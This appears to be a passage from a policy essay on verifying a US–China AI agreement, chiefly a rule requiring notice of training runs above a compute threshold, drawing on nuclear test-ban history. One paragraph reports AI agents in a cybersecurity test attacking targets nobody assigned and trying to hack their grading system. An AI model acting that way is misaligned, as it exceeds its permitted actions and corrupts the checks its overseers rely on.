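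These powers let Beijing investigate a data centre, but they do not give Washington access to it. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as such a body. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence, could also apply to what inspectors saw. A Chinese company would therefore take a serious risk by cooperating without its government's permission, and foreign inspectors would need written legal protection.

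China's leaders could probably authorise a visit faster than an American president could, and could withdraw permission just as fast. In the United States, a company might delay inspectors for weeks by going to court, even if the government wanted to let them in. Beijing could easily mistake this for obstruction, so the agreement should specify how long a court case may delay a visit before the delay counts as a refusal.

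## How much certainty is enough, and what follows a suspected breach?

An agreement must fix how many inspections each side may demand, and measurements alone do not determine the number. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and according to Daley, neither came from a technical expert.

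### Three inspections or seven

In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) told Khrushchev that the United States had cut its request from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. Kennedy also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. Khrushchev replied that he still thought inspection unnecessary and would allow two or three visits only for the sake of an agreement. He also believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered between two and four, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The disagreement was over two informal conversations held without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

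Sharing more data did not resolve the disagreement. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks of January 1963 records ten meetings, at which the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations and both sides exchanged noise measurements for proposed monitoring sites. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the remaining difference came from "two different lines of reasoning". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), describes a dispute about the order of negotiation as well as the number of inspections. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first, while the Western governments first wanted to know what inspectors could do. The Western position had some logic, since three thorough visits might reveal more than seven restricted ones.

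Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years. A newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. But in July Khrushchev withdrew his consent to any inspections. The negotiators then left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and American officials began preparing larger underground tests.

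An AI agreement could shrink in the same way. If the two governments could not agree on how to check training runs, they might settle for notifying each other of new large data centres, which satellites can see.

### Who decides what is adequate?

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) argues that judging a rival's compliance is itself a political problem. According to Gallagher, governments agreed on verification when influential people at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought the burden of checking it was tolerable. Technical evidence restricts what anyone can reasonably claim, because instruments have known detection limits and false-alarm rates. Within those restrictions, politicians decide how much risk to accept.

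Both sides of the test ban debate argued from the same uncertainty. A bomb that explodes in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, so a state could in principle hide a test. Daley recounts that opponents of a complete ban assumed the geology and construction most favourable to a cheat, and treated any remaining chance of evasion as unacceptable. Supporters emphasised how difficult the deception would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in 1963 that Washington said tests below five kilotons could escape detection, but that advances in seismology were making the demand for inspections look unwarranted.

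Gallagher (2002) points out in *Verification and advanced co-operative security* that a state may demand strict verification because it wants confidence in the agreement or because it wants the talks to fail. A state that prefers weak checks may care more about reaching an agreement than about compliance, or may mainly want to protect its own secrets. One useful test of motive is whether critics will say what evidence would satisfy them.

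Some critics set a standard that no evidence could meet. Krass's *Verification*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes three schools of thought in Washington. One cared only about violations large enough to matter militarily. Another treated even small breaches as serious because they showed whether the other side kept its word. The third expected the Soviet Union to prove that it was not cheating, and argued that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". That statement is true of any country, whether or not it has hidden anything.

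Politics also shapes the treaties that governments do sign. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as how far inspectors could go and whether inspections were automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. START I scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19, although both cover weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. The exact scores depend on the paper's choice of weights, but small changes in the weights would not explain a 40-point gap.

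### What negotiators would have to fix

The IAEA addressed a similar problem by setting four numbers: the amount of nuclear material that matters, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the advisers who proposed values in 1977 called them provisional guidelines, not requirements. An AI agreement would need similar numbers, along with a rule for adding up the parts of a training run that a developer has split.

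A percentage of a country's computing power would be a poor way to define the smallest breach that the verifier must catch. Krass discusses a proposal to treat a ban on producing nuclear explosives as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. But 1 per cent of the stockpile each year was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. One per cent of a year's computing would be slightly more than one run of 10^26 FLOP in a country with a million covered chips, and almost nine runs in a country with seven million. An absolute amount, such as one run at the threshold, would give both governments the same assurance.

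The required chance of detection depends on the purpose of the checks. Krass contrasts a verifier who wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation with one who thinks 30 per cent would deter a cheat, and concludes that neither is objectively right. The American standard for arms treaties sets no percentage. *FMCT Verification* (Ford 2009) explains that the negotiator Paul Nitze wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit, and that Secretary of State James Baker later extended the standard to patterns of smaller violations. In Ford's example, 30 secret warheads would matter less if China already had 200 to 300 than if it had none. By the same reasoning, a hidden training run matters most if it is much larger than any the state has announced. The agreement could require a moderate chance of detecting a run just above the threshold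 and a much higher chance of detecting one ten times as large, which should also be easier to detect.

The rule for split runs has to cover training divided over time as well as between places. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP in spring and adds another 5 × 10^25 in autumn. If the parties count each session separately, the company never has to give notice. If they count all the computation that produced the final weights, the run crosses the threshold during the autumn session. The same rule would apply to a run spread over several companies or countries, if the verifier could link the parts. Daley adds that the parties must decide when better training methods have made the threshold obsolete.

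### When an alarm comes too late

For a notice rule, the allowed delay may be the most important number, because the verifier wants warning while the model is still in training. As in the earlier example, suppose that each day's checks have a 2 per cent chance of detecting a hidden run, but that investigators then need 14 days to confirm an alarm. At the chip speed and rate of use assumed earlier, the results for a run of 10^26 FLOP are:

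| Chips in the hidden run | Length of the run | Chance of an alarm before it ends | Chance of an alarm at least 14 days before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20,000** | 145 days | 95% | 93% |
| **100,000** | 29 days | 44% | 26% |
| **200,000** | 14.5 days | 25% | 1% |

The investigation hardly affects the chance of a timely finding in the slow run, but it makes a timely finding almost impossible in the fastest. Faster runs may be easier to spot, since they leave more false records each day. If the daily chance of an alarm rose in proportion to the number of chips, it would be 10 per cent for the 29-day run, and the chance of an alarm at least 14 days before the end would rise to 79 per cent. For the fastest run, the chance of an alarm that early would still be only about 11 per cent. If the parties exchanged data every six months, as under New START, all three runs could start and finish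 between two exchanges.

The parties could shorten the investigation or check more often. The lower notice trigger and the small, isolated groups of chips described earlier would also help.

### A million checks and one false alarm a day

More frequent checks have a cost of their own. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose it carries out one million checks a day and wrongly reports a violation once in every million checks:

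1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 false alarm a day, or about 365 a year

If a real breach caused one further alarm during the year, only one alarm in 366 would be genuine, even though the system correctly clears 99.9999 per cent of honest records. A government that protested after every alarm would accuse its rival falsely almost daily, but if it ignored them all, it would miss the breach. Counting alarms would not help much, because chance alone would typically shift the yearly total by about 19, enough to hide a dozen real ones.

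A notice rule may not need so many checks. By the sampling formula given earlier, 3,000 checks a day would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a breach hidden in 0.1 per cent of that day's records, and would cause only about one false alarm a year. Cankaya's number is larger because the design is meant to enforce broader rules. The number of false alarms also depends on the error rate, which nobody can know before a long trial. If one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, even 3,000 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year.

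### Fault or malice?

An alarm shows only that a record and a repeated computation do not match. Cankaya notes that the cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. If the accused state can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection deters cheating less. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to run trials to learn which false alarms are common, and to agree on a sequence of steps that reliably leads to a finding of technical error or malice.

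Suppose that, in such a sequence, repeating the check clears 95 per cent of the alarms, repair logs and similar records explain 80 per cent of the rest, and experts who read the disputed records resolve three-quarters of what remains.

| Step | Alarms a year | What the accused state reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat the check on other machines** | 365 | Almost nothing new |
| **Disclose repair logs, software versions and neighbouring records** | 18 | How often chips fail and when the site is busy |
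| **Let agreed experts read the disputed records** | 4 | Possibly customers' data, training methods or government work |
| **Inspect the machines** | 1 | The layout of the site and whatever else inspectors notice |

The investigators could attribute a mismatch to a technical fault if, for example, the same chip made the same error on harmless test data. They would have grounds to suspect malice if the mismatches came from one group of chips, the logs for that group were missing and the unexplained work added up to a training run. A third possibility is that a company broke the rule without its government's knowledge. Gallagher stresses that a verifier needs to know why a violation happened as well as whether it did, because a careless company and a deceitful government require different responses.

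An innocent state loses some privacy at every step. It also has to worry that its rival will set off alarms on purpose to see more. The agreement could reduce this danger by limiting how often either side may go beyond a repeated check, though a cheating state could then try to use up the other side's quota by causing harmless faults.

Under a notice rule, a state that did not want to open the records of a disputed period, perhaps because an intelligence agency had used the chips, could instead file a late notice that treated all the unexplained hours as a training run. Its rival would learn how large the run could have been without seeing the work. Repeated late notices would defeat the purpose of early warning, so the agreement would have to limit them too.

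Some investigations will end without a clear answer. American compliance reports allow for this with findings such as "likely violation" and "highly probable violation", as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes. Using these labels is more honest than forcing a verdict, but the parties would have to decide which of them justified a penalty.

### What the other state can do about it

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection does not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. This means that the certainty a verifier needs depends on the response it can threaten. If a state gains G from undetected cheating and loses L when caught, the chance of detection that removes the average gain is

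p = G / (G + L)

In the invented example used earlier, G was 10 and L was 40, so p was 20 per cent. If the loss were only 5, p would rise to 67 per cent. If the state lost nothing, detection would have to be certain.

That last case is close to what Iklé called a restorative response, in which the injured state only rebuilds the position it would have had without the agreement. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes Iklé's summary of the cheat's view: "heads you lose, tails we're even". The problem is acute for a notice rule because each state may already train whatever it likes. If one side answered a secret run by ending its own notices, the cheat would lose only the warnings it had been receiving, so a stronger response has to take away something else.

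Confidential consultation is the mildest response, and it suits honest mistakes. Krass's book for SIPRI warns against public accusations when a disobedient or incompetent official may be responsible for a violation, because a government accused by foreigners will usually defend its people instead of quietly correcting the fault. But consultation also gives a cheating state time to finish, so it needs a deadline measured in days.

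The parties could also agree that a confirmed breach leads to closer inspection, such as more frequent checks at the site for a year. This makes a second breach harder to hide and somewhat reduces the violator's privacy, but it does not remove the model that the first breach produced. Daley proposes suspending reciprocal market access as a further step. Sanctions can work, and Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci thought they played an important part in changing North Korea's decisions during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s.

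Trade penalties would be awkward between the United States and China, because both already use trade restrictions in other disputes. If Washington had already blocked chip sales for reasons unrelated to the agreement, it could not threaten to block them as a penalty. Beijing would also want assurance that compliance would keep the market open, and the Iran nuclear deal gives it reason for doubt. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A specific benefit created by the agreement, such as faster licences for certain chips, would be easier to suspend after a breach and restore afterwards.

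The last resort is withdrawal. The 1963 test ban treaty let a party leave if another country's nuclear test threatened its security, and the United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions in exchange for this right. Leaving an agreement to exchange notices would hurt both states, especially the one that relied more on the other's notices.

Governments may also hesitate to respond at all. Iklé expected injured states to avoid a confrontation that could endanger more important policies. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, which called for tougher standards, complained that Washington had detected a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and then argued about what to do. The foundation considered the radar a violation of the treaty on missile defences. Daley therefore wants the parties to define in advance what counts as a significant breach and what should follow. This would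 reduce delay, although neither state could force the other to carry out the agreed response.

### Two parties and no outside judge

In a dispute between only the United States and China, the accuser and the accused would have equal authority. The UN Security Council could not decide the matter, since both have a veto there. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) discusses the physicist Zia Mian's suggestion that the International Court of Justice should settle arms control disputes, but doubts that the court would be quick or effective enough. The court would be too slow to stop a 29-day training run.

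American and Soviet negotiators relied on joint commissions instead. The START I commission brought together diplomats, military officials and technical experts several times a year, and either side could call a special session. Its discussions were confidential, and its decisions needed the consent of both governments. According to Wasil and colleagues, it helped resolve disputes under the treaty. Confidentiality lets a state correct a mistake without public embarrassment, but it leaves legislators and voters unable to judge whether their government has been too trusting or too suspicious.

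When a step requires both states' consent, the accused state can block it by refusing or by not attending meetings. By the time the United States accused Russia of violating New START, the treaty's commission had not met for more than a year. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by allowing some steps without a joint decision. For example, if the commission had not explained an alarm within five days, the verifier could automatically gain the right to take the next step. The accused state could still refuse, but it would then be breaking a clear rule.

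A technical panel could settle narrower questions, such as whether a chip had failed. Daley suggests that experts who test verification systems should agree on their assumptions beforehand, disclose their funding, repeat one another's work and state how uncertain their results are. The same practices would suit a panel that investigated alarms. Some of its members would need security clearance, and it could publish its conclusions without revealing methods that would help a state cheat.

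Choosing the panel would be difficult. With equal numbers of American and Chinese experts, it could deadlock like the joint secretariat described earlier. A neutral chair could break the tie, but the Soviet Union rejected a similar idea in 1961, when it opposed a single administrator for the test ban's detection system and wanted a three-man body instead. Khrushchev would not subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". Two great powers might accept a neutral expert's opinion on a broken chip more easily than on whether one of them had cheated. The panel could therefore report only its findings, like the secretariat.

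### Testing together before there is a treaty

Daley proposes that the two countries start joint testing before their negotiating positions harden. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Opponents could still demand more certainty, but they would have to argue against measured error rates instead of inventing new doubts whenever an agreement was close. This could slow the feedback loop between secrecy and doubt, though Daley does not expect it to end the loop.

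The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades working out how to monitor a complete nuclear test ban. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits it with preserving the idea of a ban when governments had little interest in one. In the group's first technical test, in 1984, participants exchanged mainly summary measurements of seismic signals (Console, *The GSE Story*). Some of the group's concepts later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

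Two decades would be far too long for AI, and Daley notes that the group also worked within existing arms control institutions, which AI lacks. Daley therefore wants short rounds of testing that the participants can revise, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Technical success did not produce a working ban. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the 1996 treaty, which has never entered into force.

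Governments can also dismiss unofficial work, as happened during the test ban talks of 1962. American and Soviet scientists meeting privately in London endorsed automatic seismic stations as a way to monitor a ban, and Khrushchev welcomed this as a sign of progress. Kennedy replied that the American scientists had spoken only for themselves, and that none was a seismologist or had discussed the matter with responsible officials. Governments could dismiss unofficial tests of AI monitors in the same way unless government engineers took part and were allowed to share the results.

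## Should such an agreement stay narrow?

The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, and American officials then began preparing larger ones. Under a narrow AI agreement, both governments could likewise keep the rule while developers did their most important work outside it. A wider agreement would be harder to get around, but it would expose more secrets and take longer to negotiate.

### The case for starting small

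Each rule in an agreement needs its own evidence. For a notice rule, the verifier has to know how many chips a state has, how it uses them and how large each training run is. If the agreement also limited research, the verifier would need to know what individual scientists were working on. The danger could grow faster than the number of rules, because a rival can combine the evidence gathered for different rules.

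A rule about one measurable thing also leaves less to dispute. Many people in Washington and San Francisco now want to "pace" AI, meaning to choose how fast it develops rather than stop it. Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. If the two governments promised to pace AI, each could accuse the other of breaking the promise, and neither could prove it. Under a narrow rule on training runs, they might still argue about how to count a run that a company had split in two, but a technical panel could settle much of that.

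In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose something smaller than a notice rule. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for a few dangers, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Each government would then act, for its own reasons, on what it had learned. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any deal in which the two sides trade concessions. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides trusted each other more.

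Because each government reveals only what it chooses, such an exchange avoids the transparency-security trade-off but would do little to reassure a suspicious rival. American officials could learn how Chinese laboratories test for dangerous abilities and still not know whether China had started a very large training run. But the meetings could prepare for a notice rule by bringing together the people who would have to design the monitors. This would depend on whom the governments sent. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the 2024 talks in Geneva drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials. Asia Society, however, describes the American team as generalists too.

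Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also argues against a package deal. Each side should see enough of what the other fears, and how it is responding, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. A notice rule would serve this aim better than an exchange of methods, because each government would learn something about what its rival was building.

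Asia Society thinks a process of at least one or two years could produce a flexible, layered arrangement. It expects neither a single arms control treaty nor a purely technical exchange. Expert bodies would compare their evaluations, diplomats and security officials would supervise, and the two governments would add narrow measures on risks that both recognise, starting with cyber attacks and biological weapons. A notice rule could be one of these layers. If each layer had its own staff and evidence, a dispute over one might not end the others, although a crisis over Taiwan could still stop all of them.

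### A threshold that ages

A fixed compute threshold gradually loses its meaning as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, work that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take the following amount after t years:

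C = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

The table shows what this would mean for verification, at the chip speed and rate of use assumed earlier.

| Years after signing | Compute for the same ability | Chips needed to finish in 145 days | Share of a year's time on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^26 FLOP | 20,000 | 0.8% |
| **1** | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6,700 | 0.26% |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,200 | 0.09% |
| **3** | 3.7 × 10^24 | 740 | 0.03% |

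After one year, the necessary chips would fit in a site of less than 10 megawatts, and the image-recognition program described earlier missed every data centre below that size. After two years, a verifier would have to check about 3,400 random records instead of 375 to keep a 95 per cent chance of finding such a run.

The real rate may now be higher. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If the compute needed for the same work fell by 90% each year, that work would take 10^24 FLOP after two years, and 200 chips could finish it in 145 days.

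Progress can also come in jumps. According to the 2024 estimate, one invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery could make a threshold obsolete soon after negotiators agree on it.

How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If a government wants warning that its rival is about to move ahead, a fixed threshold could work for several years. Developers who want the most capable model will probably keep using as many chips as they can get, so their largest runs would stay above 10^26 FLOP. The rule would miss developers who could match last year's best model with far less compute. If a government fears a particular ability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, a threshold that catches models with that ability today could miss them within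 a year or two.

### Work that the rule does not reach

A notice rule covers the training of a model but not what people or other programs do with it afterwards. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Under a notice rule, OpenAI might have had to announce the training of the underlying model, but the notice would not have warned anyone of the attack.

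The rule also misses abilities that a finished model gains from reasoning for longer. MIRI's agreement focuses on training, but MIRI says that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures.

AI research often needs little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these methods took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. That is a hundred-thousandth of the notice rule's threshold, and eight H100s could perform that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

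But small experiments do not always predict what will work at full scale. According to Scher, developers report that many promising ideas fail in larger tests, and some of the most important inventions help large models much more than small ones. A state could therefore find ideas in secret but would often need many more chips to confirm that they worked at full scale. A notice rule could still catch the full-scale run if it remained above the threshold.

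Developers could also move to another country. MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States stopped developing AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A notice rule gives developers less reason to move because they could still train any model at home, though a company might go abroad to keep a model secret. The two governments could require notice from their own companies wherever they operated, but checking this would require help from the countries where the data centres were.

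### Reviews, expiry dates and new members

MIRI's proposal would allow the parties to change their thresholds after the agreement took effect. Under a notice rule, the two governments could divide the threshold by three every January. If efficiency improved at the estimated rate, the threshold would never be too high by more than a factor of three. If another invention like the transformer appeared just before a review, the threshold could be too high by a factor of about 22.

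Regularly lowering the threshold would keep the rule relevant but make it less narrow. After three years the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's agreement puts DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Both governments would then have to announce training runs that many companies could afford, and monitors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips. The parties would get better warning, but the rule would no longer expose so little, which was part of the original case for it.

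They would also have to decide what happened if they disagreed. If each cut needed the consent of both governments, either could block cuts until the threshold had no effect. If cuts took effect unless both objected, companies would face new duties that no legislature had recently approved. Negotiating every change would probably be too slow. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

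An expiry date would force both governments to reconsider the whole agreement, including whether its filters still protected their secrets from newer methods of analysis. A two-year term would suit a notice rule fairly well, because if the agreement lapsed, either state could keep sending notices voluntarily while talks continued. Expiry would be more dangerous for a cap on training, because each side would prepare to start a larger run the day the cap ended. New START also shows that two governments may let an agreement lapse for reasons that have little to do with how well it worked.

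New members could close some of the gaps abroad. A country that hosts large data centres might join with only one duty, which is to report when someone rents enough chips for a notifiable run. The United States and China could keep the power to change the rule. The MIRI agreement similarly gives control to a council that initially has only these two members, partly because a small council can respond faster. Host countries might resent reporting under an agreement they could not amend, so the two governments would probably have to offer them something, such as easier access to chips.

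### The broad alternative

Researchers at MIRI want to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction far exceeds the risk governments accept from other technologies. A notice rule would be much too weak for this purpose, since either state could announce a dangerous training run and then carry it out.

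Under the MIRI agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The 20,000 chips in the earlier examples would reach the upper limit in a day and a half.

The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the rate of use assumed earlier, would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Members would stop chips from reaching countries outside the agreement. They could also impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence and, if sanctions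 failed, disrupt the project by other means.

These limits on chips would not stay effective without limits on research. Suppose a task took 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began. If research cut the necessary compute by two-thirds each year, the task would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could do it in about three weeks. MIRI's authors warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They call research restrictions "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to prevent this.

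The argument is consistent if its estimate of the danger is right, but the halt would require a great deal from both states and might last for decades. The authors acknowledge that it would cost industry money, could leak sensitive information and "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Governments could also misuse central control of computing to strengthen authoritarian rule, though the authors think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more. They accept that the political will does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A notice rule could be one of these first steps, whether or not either government wanted to go further.

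### What it takes to check research

Scher, who also works at MIRI, lists 28 measures that could help governments verify limits on research, but does not say which research they should ban. Some of the measures are fairly mild, such as protecting whistleblowers, interviewing scientists or asking at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no banned research is under way. Scher admits that a highly capable cheat could easily defeat the signed statements.

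Other measures would reach far into a laboratory's daily work:

- Auditors might work full-time in AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have worked at power plants since 1978.
- Inspectors might oversee monitoring software on researchers' computers, and some researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones.
- Authorities might review research plans before work began and papers before publication.
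- Automated systems might read every question that users sent to a model, and every answer, to see whether anyone was using it for banned research.

Each of these would affect several of the interests that states call sovereignty. The last would make a rival's verification system depend on reading conversations that could stay sealed under a notice rule. Automated tools could do most of the reading and report only suspected violations, as Scher recommends, but each state would still have to trust those tools. Scher warns that governments could misuse badly protected measures for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research.

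Even with all this intrusion, a secret data centre could stay hidden. Scher considers this the hardest problem and expects intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to be the best ways to find one. Today, perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced AI research, so a government could keep track of many of them. If AI systems take over the research, a secret project may need only chips and a capable model, leaving few people who could report it.

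One of the measures could also support an agreement wider than a notice rule but narrower than MIRI's. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might invent such a method on a few chips, but to make full use of it, the laboratory would probably want the large monitored clusters. Inspectors could therefore look for forbidden research when someone applied it on a large scale, without monitoring every scientist. The code would contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, so the review would need a filter at least as good as the sealed room described earlier.

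### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject both narrow and broad agreements. To support the institute's objection to counting and capping AI, they point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. In their view, nobody can usefully inspect or limit the computing time, model weights, electricity and engineers on which AI competition depends. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

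Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts enforce treaties against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party can let its own companies ignore them. Germany broke the limits in the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and other governments knew but did nothing. Dodge and Hochberg therefore want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and expertise without negotiating.

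Dodge and Hochberg's point about unequal enforcement is a stronger objection to a broad agreement than to a narrow one. If a broad agreement banned large training runs and China secretly continued them, China could overtake the United States. If a narrow agreement required both states to announce their runs and China hid some, American companies would lose some privacy but could still train the same models. The history is also more mixed than they suggest, since the Soviet Union did destroy the missiles that the INF Treaty banned.

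Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI arms control could not be enforced, citing restricted chips that leaked through false paperwork and Chinese organisations that sought to use such chips through cloud services. But their own policy of denying China chips requires stopping the same leaks. An agreement would at least give China's government, if not the owners of smuggled chips, some reason to help count the chips. Their argument that Beijing will join only if it expects to gain an advantage is stronger. But each government could gain from a notice rule, because it would receive warnings that it could not otherwise get.

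### Why China might refuse second place

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so the same rule would affect them differently. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the United States has seven million chips and China has one million. If both accepted a cap of 10^26 FLOP on each training run, the United States could no longer use its extra chips for larger runs, though it could still do more of them. If each state instead halved the chips it used for training, the American advantage would stay at seven to one. China would therefore have reason to prefer the cap, and the United States would have reason to prefer the halving.

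*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling, presumably by restricting China's access to computing power, to encourage a mutual deal. The first claim seems sound, but the second depends on whether Beijing believes that Washington would relax its restrictions in return. If Chinese leaders expect the restrictions to continue anyway, the threat gives them a reason to build up their own chip industry but no reason to sign.

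Amodei's September essay shows the difficulty. He proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, that companies and governments in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing progress would give developers time to work on safety without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad.

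Anthropic had argued for such controls before. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits export controls with helping democracies keep a large lead in compute. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company said in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one.

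China's commerce ministry quickly called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", and one Chinese researcher pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan reports. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing sees irony in Washington asking for cooperation while restricting the computing power that cooperation would need.

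In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". It rejected a general pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A government could consistently hold both views, since it may fear both an uncontrolled AI system and its rival's use of a controlled one. But if it asks the rival to slow down while defending its own lead, the rival will probably see both as a single policy.

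A notice rule would avoid much of this conflict because it would leave both the American lead and China's chance to catch up as they were, but export controls would still affect it. If China gave notice of a training run using chips that Washington wanted to keep from it, American officials could use the notice to look for the chips' suppliers. The two governments could agree not to use notices to enforce export controls, but China would have no good way to check this, since officials would still know what the notices said. The chip register would create the same problem on a larger scale.

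MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks, and say that even people who want tighter controls can support safety talks. Leaving them out seems workable for exchanging methods and perhaps for a notice rule. It would be much harder for a cap on training, because China would give up the runs that might let it catch up while the United States kept the controls holding China back. Washington has not settled its own policy. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and considers something in between more likely.

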